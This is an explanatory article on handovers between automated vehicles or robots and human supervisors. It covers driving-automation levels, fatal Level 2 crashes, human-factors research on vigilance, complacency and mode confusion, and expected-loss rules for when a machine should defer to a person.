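# Human oversight and handover in partially autonomous vehicles and robots

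## What a handover is and who does what

A handover is the transfer of control, or of a single decision, from a machine to a person. Cars that steer themselves on motorways, driverless taxis and many robots depend on handovers because their learned software sometimes encounters situations it cannot handle. A person, who may have been doing something else a moment earlier, then has to take the wheel, answer a question or stop the machine.

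In a motorway traffic jam, an automated system is steering, braking and watching the surrounding traffic while the person in the driver's seat reads messages. The queue reaches a crash scene that the system cannot negotiate, so it issues a takeover request, a signal that the person must take control. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person looks up, takes over the steering and pedals, and drives around the wreck. The outline of this case comes from iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, ISO's edition of the main technical standard. In a companion example, a radar sensor fails and the system can no longer reliably detect objects in its path, so it slows down while it waits for the person to respond.

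### How the driving task divides

The same standard is better known by its American number, J3016. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is a voluntary standard written by SAE International, an association of engineers. It starts from the "dynamic driving task", meaning everything a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task excludes choosing a destination or a departure time.

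J3016 sorts systems into levels mainly by three tasks: sustaining control of steering and speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, and performing the fallback. The fallback is whatever has to happen when the system fails or the car is about to leave the conditions its makers designed it for. A person can perform the fallback by driving on manually or by bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. A system may be able to do all of the ordinary driving without being able to perform the fallback in every case.

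| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | What the person may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Must watch the road throughout |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person, when the system requests it | May look away, but must be ready to drive |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | May sleep, or be absent |

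Level 0 has no sustained automation, and at Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed but not both. Level 5 is Level 4 without restrictions on where and when the system can drive.

Those restrictions make up the operating domain: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions a system is designed for. The domain of BMW's Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, was narrow. According to the enthusiast site BMWBlog, it worked only up to 60 km/h, and not in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C. Level 3 and Level 4 systems must detect the limits of their domain and enforce them. At Level 2, the driver has to judge whether the system suits the road and weather. The limits are not always sharp. In one of J3016's examples, a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines gets past a short faded stretch by using its map and following the car in front, and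 issues a request only when the lines disappear for longer.

A J3016 level applies to whichever function is running, so one car can be at Level 3 in a motorway jam and at Level 2 ten minutes later. The level reflects the manufacturer's intention, because no complete set of tests could establish it from outside. SAE International explains that a role is what the design expects of someone, whether or not that person is doing it. Someone who has fallen asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car therefore still counts as its fallback. J3016 specifies who is supposed to act, but not whether they can or will, and it leaves legal duties to national law.

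### What is on the road in late 2026

In Europe and the United States, Level 2 and Level 4 are spreading, while carmakers have largely backed away from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot in January 2026. It was the only Level 3 system on private cars in the US, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW followed within weeks because the technology was expensive and drivers could use it in only a few situations, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). BMW had charged an extra €6,000 for it, according to Heise's *Autonomous Driving*. S&P Global (2026) found that limited use and regular deactivation had disappointed customers of such systems. General Motors is still moving towards Level 3, with a planned eyes-off system that will start on the 2028 Cadillac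 Escalade IQ, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

BMW's replacement is what the industry calls "Level 2+". J3016 does not include this label, and it rules out fractional or qualified levels because they blur who does what. The driver of a Level 2+ car must still do all the watching that Level 2 requires, however capable the car is. Such systems are reaching more roads and cheaper cars. Mercedes chose certain Californian cities for early access, in December 2026, to a system that assists the driver from one address to another, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. A later round-up by Walford describes a hands-free system that Ford plans for a $28,350 electric pickup.

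At Level 4, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator data showing that its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. So in these two markets, the person who receives a handover is now likely to be a driver who should have been watching all along or a member of staff somewhere else, and rarely someone reading in a traffic jam.

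### Four human roles

The driver of a Level 2 car has the widest duty to notice problems. J3016 calls this duty supervision, which means monitoring what the system does, correcting it when necessary, and doing the rest of the driving. A Level 2 system can recognise and respond to only some events, so the driver has to notice and respond to the others, and correct any mistake in the steering or braking. The driver has this duty even when the system allows hands off the wheel.

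At Level 3 the person does not drive but must be ready to take over, and J3016 calls them the "fallback-ready user". The system must detect that it is failing or about to leave its operating domain, and must issue a request early enough for the person to respond. The person needs only to be receptive to that request, much as people notice a fire alarm when it rings without having monitored it, to use SAE International's example. They should also notice some failures without a request. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, they should feel it and take over, but they are not expected to see that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror.

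A remote assistant, such as a member of Waymo's remote staff, helps a driverless vehicle from a distance. The vehicle has to detect that it is stuck and request help. In one of J3016's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The software still does all of the driving. A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes in real time from outside the vehicle and can overrule the system. The distinction also affects the automation level, because a driverless car that needs a remote person to perform its fallback is a Level 3 system even with nobody on board.

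J3016 covers only road vehicles, so it assigns no role to the operator who supervises or corrects a robot. Who has to notice a robot's failure depends on how its makers set it up, and can change from one movement to the next. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, describes a hypothetical robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The gripper closes without securing the cup. A sensor that reports only the gripper's position would show that it had closed, but not whether it held the cup. Touch sensors might detect the miss, and the robot could then call for help. Without them, the operator has to notice it. The operator can see that the grasp failed but not why. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for that cup, or the movement may have come too late.

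### Requests and unnoticed errors

Even a late takeover request is useful, because it alerts the person that something is wrong and that they must take control immediately. If the system doesn't detect its own error, it issues no request. The car keeps driving smoothly, and the person can notice the problem only if they are already watching the road.

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show what this requires of a driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph at night with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, switched on. A car ahead swerved out of the lane to avoid a stationary Honda. The Ford hit the Honda and killed its driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E, doing 72.4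 mph in a 45 mph work zone, hit two stopped cars, and both of their drivers died. Neither Ford recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before the impact.

The drivers' conduct mattered a good deal. The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was looking at the infotainment screen and relying too much on the automation, and that the Philadelphia driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. But it also concluded that the cars' collision avoidance systems likely could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. Under J3016, missing such a vehicle would not necessarily count as a system failure, because the definition excludes momentary lapses caused by a Level 2 system's inherent limits. A Level 2 car can miss a stopped vehicle while working exactly as intended, and the driver is there to respond when it does.

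If a Level 3 car fails to detect the same vehicle, it issues no takeover request. The design permits the person to be reading at that moment, so nobody has the job of catching the error. The same is true at Level 4. A system above Level 2 must therefore drive better and also detect when its own driving is about to become unreliable.

### Why a learned system's errors are hard to list

That would be easier if engineers could list in advance every way the software might go wrong. They can come close for much of the hardware. For example, a radar unit losing power or no longer returning data is a known fault that engineers can test for.

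Much of the software is trained rather than written as a rule for each situation. Engineers adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. A perception model turns sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, including where the lanes run, which shapes are vehicles and how fast they are moving. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, the signals on its Level 3 cars came from cameras, ultrasonic sensors, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A learned controller uses the description to steer and brake a car or to move a robot's arm or gripper. Gao and colleagues note that one model may do both jobs, or that several learned parts may work alongside conventional software.

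Nobody wrote the rules, so nobody can read through them to find missing cases. Developers have to look for those cases by testing, which can cover only a sample of situations. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the safety of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, describes the limits of this testing. Conditions in use differ from those in training and testing, and a good average score can hide rare, severe failures. Simulation results are only useful to the extent that the simulator models the world accurately, while physical trials cover a limited number of scenarios for a limited time. A change to the hardware, software or task can also invalidate earlier test results.

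Errors also combine. The same command can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another, and parts that passed their tests separately can fail together because they rest on incompatible assumptions. In a long task, a small mistake in perception may go unnoticed until the robot has touched something. A designer can give a car a list of known reasons to request a takeover, such as a dead radar or heavy rain, but the list will never be complete. For any other problem, the machine needs a general way to detect that its output has become unreliable, or a person has to be watching.

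### The chain from trouble to response

A handover that works has to hold at each of these links:

1. The machine, or the person supervising it, notices that something is wrong.
2. The controller either acts by itself or passes the decision to a person. The rule that settles which is its deferral rule.
3. The request reaches somebody, whether in the driver's seat, at a remote desk or beside the robot.
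4. That person is fit to respond and has time to. In a car, a driver monitoring system judges their attention, and their takeover time has to fit within the time budget, the interval between the request and the hazard.
5. If nobody responds, the machine falls back on something else. For a car this is usually a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it stops or pulls over by itself.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can itself be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Human intervention also offers little protection when the operator learns of the problem too late or lacks the information, time or authority to act on it.

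In the traffic jam described at the start, the car performed the first step of the handover, and the driver had several seconds to complete the rest. In San Antonio, the driver had to perform the first step too, but was looking at a screen.

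## Why people who supervise automation are caught out

The San Antonio driver was looking at a screen, but distraction is only part of the explanation. Radar observers, control-room operators and airline pilots, who had training and strong reasons to concentrate, have missed things in much the same way. Psychologists began to study the problem during the Second World War and have since found several ways a supervisor can fail, some of which affect people who are alert and looking straight at the hazard.

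### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, where a computer keeps the process steady and a person watches. By "irony", Bainbridge means a result that is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, which are mostly routine. The operator is left with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. In practice, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

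Operators who take over from automation need skills that it has kept them from practising. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-judged actions, while a novice overshoots and then overcorrects. Physical skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent months watching may perform like a novice, and must take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

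An operator also needs to know what the process is doing and where it is heading. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out. An operator who has to take over immediately must act without that knowledge.

Monitoring is no easier, because the company installed the computer to make certain decisions faster or better than a person, then asked a person to check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". It is also miserable work, because it is boring but carries a lot of responsibility. At one plant, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. More reliable automation also gives operators less practice, so their employer may have to spend more on training them.

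*Ironies of Automation* contains little data of its own. It makes several claims about attention, trust, understanding and skill, and other researchers have tested many of them separately.

### Falling vigilance

British airborne radar observers hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a simulated radar display, the "Clock Test", and had people watch it for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, according to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

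Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that nobody can watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Mackworth found a 10% loss, which leaves most of a watcher's performance intact, so the claim overstates his result. The decline also depends on the task. In some experiments people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they still missed signals. A road is a much busier display than a radar screen, so Mackworth's figure doesn't apply directly to drivers.

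Two other findings in the chapter probably matter more for cars. The first is that people detect fewer signals when signals are rare, and a good driver-assistance system makes them very rare. The second is that much of the decline comes from observers becoming less ready to report a signal. Researchers can measure this readiness separately from the ability to tell a signal from its background, and in many experiments only the readiness fell. The observers had learned that signals were unlikely and wanted stronger evidence before responding. The same adjustment would be quite reasonable for a driver whose car has braked correctly hundreds of times, but it would leave them less ready to step in when the car fails to brake.

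### Complacency when the machine seems steady

In aviation research, complacency means assuming without good reason that a system is working properly. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. Forty people each completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored a set of gauges for faults. For some people the routine caught a constant share of the faults, and for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the faults that the routine missed.

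Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe the design in more detail, for a group of 24. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The routine caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and 9 (56.25%) at low reliability. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot that a pointer had shifted. People whose routine varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the missed faults after the fourth block, while the detection rate stayed low among people whose routine had constant reliability. Within the constant group, detection rates did not differ significantly between people whose routine missed seven faults in every block and people whose routine missed two.

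The researchers proposed that people form an early view of a machine and stop revising it if nothing changes. But their monitoring suffered only when they also had other tasks to do. When watching the gauges was their only job, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. A driver who only watched the road might therefore do well, but hands-free driving makes it easier to find something else to do.

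A routine that misses one fault in eight is also far less reliable than anything a carmaker could sell. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could persist at 99% reliability or more, though this extrapolates well beyond what the experiment tested. Manufacturers cannot keep drivers alert by making the automation erratic, either. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures because operators would stop trusting the system.

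### Losing the picture

Situation awareness is perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A supervisor can scan every display diligently and still lack it, a state known as being out of the loop.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which is software that recommends or makes decisions. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris considered several causes of the loss of awareness, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback, and concluded that the most likely was the shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a computer choose a route don't have to take in the facts they would need to choose it themselves.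 People who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

Automation can also hide signs of a problem from the people supervising it. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot did not notice the loss of power until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Another of their cases illustrates Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm system fails. In 1987, an airliner took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew had relied on an automatic warning, and nobody noticed that it wasn't working. The plane crashed, and all but one of the people on board died.

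### Mode confusion and automation surprise

An automation surprise happens when a system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied such surprises among airline pilots who worked with flight computers, and with Charles Billings they summarized the research in *Automation Surprises* (1997). A common source is the mode, a setting that changes what a control or display does. Some systems also change mode by themselves, for example on reaching a target altitude. A pilot who misses the change keeps taking actions that would have been correct in the previous mode. The three researchers put much of the blame on design, because the automation could do a great deal by itself but gave its operators little feedback about what it was doing.

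The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992 may have begun when the crew selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of the 3.3-degree slope they wanted, according to SA Technologies, Mica Endsley's consultancy. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree slope means losing about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending roughly four times too fast.

Drivers make simpler versions of the mistake. Wilson and colleagues observed people in Level 2 cars who believed the automation was on and handling key driving tasks when it was off. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* lists mode confusion and wrong ideas about what the cars can do among the common problems with such cars. More alertness may not help, because an alert driver can still be wrong about whether they or the car should be steering.

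### Air France 447 as a handover

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what happened next.

At 2:10:05 the speed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode in which the computers no longer keep the aircraft from stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. Lowering the nose corrects this, but one co-pilot said "I have the controls" and raised it.

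The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 and stayed wrong for 29 seconds. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds". So the crew noticed the fault quickly, but they received no message that the speed readings were unreliable. The message display listed consequences of the fault, including a maximum speed but no minimum. The other co-pilot read the messages aloud while the aircraft climbed. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

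The stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall. When the captain returned, 1 minute 37 seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft was dropping at around 10,000 feet per minute. At about that point all the recorded speeds became invalid, which silenced the stall warning. Shortly afterwards the pilot lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action appeared to set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and everybody on board died.

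BEA attributed the accident to a succession of events. The airspeed readings temporarily disagreed, and the pilot's inputs then destabilised the flight path. The crew didn't connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The pilot not flying was late to notice the deviation from the flight path, and the pilot flying didn't correct it enough. The crew recognised neither the approach to the stall nor the stall itself.

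Lack of practice explains more of this than falling vigilance or complacency, which explain little because the automation signalled that it had disconnected and both pilots responded within seconds. All three pilots had rehearsed unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year or so, but the exercise did not include the many messages they received over the Atlantic. BEA also noted that pilots encounter an approach to stall only a few times in a career, while the safety model depends on their recognising one within seconds. This is close to Bainbridge's complaint about skills that operators rarely use.

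There was probably mode confusion too. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's inputs, disappeared and then came back in a different mode, which called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot mentioned the change. BEA thought that the pilot flying may have followed the bars because he believed they would hold the cruising altitude. He may also have thought that the aircraft was flying too fast, or that it could not stall at all. BEA inferred these possibilities from a voice recording and control movements, and worded them cautiously. It is clearer that the captain came into the cockpit without an up-to-date understanding of the flight and had less than three minutes to form one.

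### Eyes on the hazard, hands on the wheel

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested the common assumption that a driver who is watching the road will brake for what they see. Its three test-track experiments involved 106 drivers and automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. After drivers had supervised the automation for 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The BlueCruise driver in San Antonio faced much the same situation.

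The experimenters had explicitly told the drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and had used reminders that kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers saw the object but did not grasp that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

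The exact percentage calls for some caution, because a garbage bag is less alarming than a car and people on a test track may trust that somebody has arranged for them not to get hurt. Nearly three-quarters of the drivers avoided a crash, and somebody looking at a phone would have had a worse chance. But the result undermines any remedy that only secures attention. A camera can check that drivers are facing the road and a sensor can check that they are holding the wheel, but neither can detect whether they believe the car is about to brake.

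Instructions did not reliably correct that belief either. A driver who has been told that a system may miss a stationary vehicle may still not recognise, with a second or two to spare, that it is missing this one. Victor and colleagues recommend designing the automation so that it does not depend on the driver, or so that drivers cannot misunderstand their role. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea to the standard remedies, arguing that training, procedures and better design can also enlarge the problem they are supposed to solve. For example, a reminder that keeps a driver's eyes on the road might make the problem worse if it persuades the driver or the manufacturer that supervision is now taken care of.

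### Does more automation always make recovery worse?

If all this is right, each further step of automation should leave people less able to cope when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found support for this in a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier experiments. More automation improved routine performance but reduced situation awareness and worsened performance after a failure. These declines were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action.

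Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the lumberjack pattern among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator. Many of the experiments that had found it used students and simplified tasks, whereas a control-room crew has years of training, written procedures and colleagues who can catch a mistake.

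Some laboratory results also suggest that automation does not always harm performance. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues (1992) had people work by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten, then by hand again, and repeated this sequence four times. They found no lasting decline in performance after the return to manual control, though ten minutes may be too short for skill or awareness to fade. Bainbridge cited work by Ephrath and Young, who found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Automation can free an overloaded person to attend to the rest of the job.

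Performance also depends on which part of the job the machine takes. Kaber and Endsley divided control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and defined ten levels of automation by how the person and computer shared that work. Thirty students then tried to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. They eliminated the most boxes when the computer helped to carry out their decisions but left the strategy to them, and fewer when it also helped to devise the strategy. However, they missed the most boxes under fully manual control.

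More automation therefore does not always make recovery worse, though it may for many drivers. The owner of a Level 2 car is in a worse position than a nuclear operator, usually supervising alone, with no procedure to consult and no simulator training. The car also decides from moment to moment how to steer and brake, and Onnasch and colleagues found the largest losses when automation took over this kind of step.

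### When the supervised system has learned its behaviour

Bainbridge thought that a computer under human supervision should make decisions using methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, and that automation "should fail obviously". Learned controllers make both harder because they have no written rules for the operator to follow and can make errors without any sign. Drivers have to learn the system's limits from experience, but they nearly always see it get things right.

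Researchers have recently begun to study how such expectations form and how supervisors' attention lapses. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) reports an experiment with 40 drivers who had little or no experience of automated driving. The researchers deliberately did not tell them about the system's limits, and made the automation fail either early or late in the final drive to see how they adapted. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) uses eye movements to distinguish supervisors who have stopped engaging with the task from those whose vigilance has dropped. The distinction is useful because rest might restore vigilance, while a disengaged supervisor probably needs something to do.

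All of these experiments were short. The 2025 drives lasted about 15 minutes, and Victor's drivers had supervised for half an hour when the obstacle appeared. A commuter may supervise the same car for hundreds of hours, through several software updates, before the car misses something important. If expectation is the main problem, the laboratory figures could well be too optimistic.

Bainbridge's advice depended on how quickly a failure develops. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. If it becomes dangerous within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. A failure in a car can become dangerous within seconds, since a car at 75 mph covers 100 metres in three seconds.

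## The rule for deciding when to defer

People who supervise automation can miss things even when they are paying attention, so a controller's low confidence does not by itself mean that a person would do better. The deferral rule has to compare the controller with the person. Engineers base such rules on expected loss, which they calculate by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The oldest version of the rule is based only on the machine.

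### Declining to answer

Chow's paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition machine that assigns each input to one of several categories but may also decline to answer, or "reject" the input. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a smaller penalty, c. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the machine should reject the input when 1 − p is greater than c. For example, if c is 0.1, the machine should answer only when its best answer is at least 90% likely to be right.

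A stricter threshold prevents more errors but also discards more answers that would have been right. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. A perception model can assign 99% probability to something false, so engineers also build separate monitors for such models.

Chow's c is the same for every input, but in practice a person has to handle the inputs the machine rejects, and may be good at some cases and bad at others.

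### Adding the person to the rule

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced Chow's fixed penalty for deferring with the expected loss of the person who decides next, a method they called "learning to defer". One of their examples is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. It should also hand over cases it is fairly confident about if the doctor is better at them. Madras and colleagues proved that their method reduces to Chow's kind of rejection when the person's loss is the same on every input.

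Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the optimal rule for the case where every error costs the same and asking is free. For an input x, the machine should defer when

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right | x).

The right-hand side refers to the best prediction anyone could make from x. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) raises the question of how a person could ever beat it. Mozannar and Sontag answer that the person may know something that x leaves out. For example, a driver may know that the stadium ahead is about to empty, while the car has only its sensors and its map.

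Neither probability is known in advance, so the system has to learn them from examples. An ordinary classifier has one output for each category and converts the outputs into shares that add up to 1. Mozannar and Sontag add one more output, for "defer". Each training example contains an input, the correct answer and the answer a person gave. The training loss is

−log(share of the correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

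Training raises the share of the correct answer on every example, but raises the share of "defer" only on examples that the person got right. Suppose the person is right with probability h on a certain kind of input. At the optimum, the share of "defer" is h/(1 + h), and the share of each answer is the probability that it is correct, divided by 1 + h. The largest share therefore goes to the option most likely to be right, whether that is an answer or deferring.

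A classifier that is too simple to learn everything makes better use of its capacity if it learns when to defer during training. The simpler method is to train it alone and compare its confidence with the person's afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, one of which the expert classifies perfectly. A simple classifier trained on all the cases fits neither group well. If it learns to defer at the same time, it can leave the first group to the expert and fit only the other.

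### A worked example

A handover also has a cost of its own. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring as a multiple of the person's error plus a fixed charge. Let m be the machine's probability of error, h the person's, L the cost of an error and c the cost of the handover. The machine should defer when

m × L > h × L + c.

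Suppose a car comes to confusing lane markings. The car has a 2% chance of making an error, and an attentive driver would have a 1% chance. An error counts as a loss of 100 units, and interrupting the driver counts as a loss of 0.5. If the car carries on, the expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2. If it defers to the driver, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it should defer.

If the driver has not been watching and their probability of error is 5%, deferring has an expected loss of 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, while carrying on still has an expected loss of 2. The car should therefore keep driving, even though the road and the software have not changed. With these values, deferring is better only if the driver's error rate is below 1.5%.

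The rule needs probabilities for the situation at hand, because averages over all driving can mislead. In the test-track experiments described earlier, 28% of drivers who were looking at the obstacle still hit it. That error rate is very high by the standards of this example, but a car about to drive into a stationary vehicle has an error probability close to 100%, so the driver is a much better choice. The car in those experiments never applied such a rule, because it gave no sign of having detected a problem.

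### What driving does to the assumptions

Researchers developed most of this theory for tasks such as reading X-rays and moderating online posts. It assumes that the person's skill stays the same, that the answer arrives before anyone needs it, and that each case has no effect on the next. None of these assumptions holds for driving. Training data is also harder to collect for driving, because a hospital can ask a radiologist to read a thousand old images, but nobody can safely put one driver through a thousand real emergency takeovers.

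**Skill changes.** Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The optimal rule keeps its form, but the person's probability of being correct depends on the time as well as the input. Mou and colleagues estimate this probability with a network that tracks whether the person's recent answers were correct. The network gets this information only from the cases it deferred, and it reuses the last result between deferrals. That may be good enough for a radiologist who receives a steady stream of images, but a driver's last takeover may have been a week ago. Mou and colleagues note that the rule could instead use measurements of the person's current state. A driver monitoring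 system might supply them.

The deferral rule also affects the person's skill, because each deferral makes them slightly more tired for the next one. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as cases accumulate. In one test, accuracy starts at 70–90% and can eventually fall to 40–50%. The system therefore plans the whole sequence, within set limits on how many cases the person receives, and saves the person for the cases where they will help most. The method beat earlier ones at every level of human involvement, though the simulated people followed the same type of fatigue curve in training and testing.

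Zhang and colleagues also assume that the cases the machine handles do the person no harm. For a driver, nearly the opposite is true, because long stretches with nothing to do erode awareness and skill. A deferral rule that adjusted for this decline would hand over control even less often, which would give the driver still less practice. Each decision might be correct by the formula while the driver became less useful as a backup.

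*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can send questions to a queue of human experts. The model should defer only if the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from asking plus the loss from the extra delay the question causes for others. That extra delay grows with the queue. Suppose the experts clear one question per round and each waiting question adds one unit of delay per round. If no more questions arrive, a queue of three adds up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units before it clears, and a queue of four adds up to 10. The fourth question therefore adds 4 units, so when the queue is long, the model should answer some questions itself that it would defer if the queue were short.

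In the same work, the system gets no feedback on questions the model answers itself, so an estimate that is too optimistic can go uncorrected. The algorithm therefore starts from pessimistic estimates and defers more often until it has evidence. This queueing model suits a remote assistance centre better than a driver in the car. It assumes that the experts are always right and that a late answer is still useful, though penalised for the delay.

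**Time runs out.** For a moving car, an answer that arrives after the hazard is worthless. The rule then needs the probability q that nobody responds within the time budget and the cost F of whatever the car does instead, such as stopping in its lane. The expected cost of deferring becomes

(1 − q) × h × L + q × F + c.

The attentive driver in the earlier example has an error rate of 1%. If the fallback carries a loss of 20 and there is a 10% chance that the driver does not respond in time, the expected loss from deferring is 0.9 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.4, against 2 for carrying on. Even a 3% chance of no response is enough to change the decision from deferring to carrying on. This assumes that the car can carry on, which it cannot do if its radar has failed or it is about to leave its operating domain.

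*Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) points out that research on learning to defer usually treats single predictions, whereas in a continuing task the value of involving a partner changes with the state of the task. A car 12 seconds from a blocked lane might do well to ask the driver now, even if it is not sure the lane is blocked, because waiting eight seconds for more information would leave the driver too little time to act.

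### Rare failures and false alarms

The formula treats the machine's probability of error as known. In practice, that probability often comes from a detector that raises an alarm when something seems wrong. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if real failures are rare.

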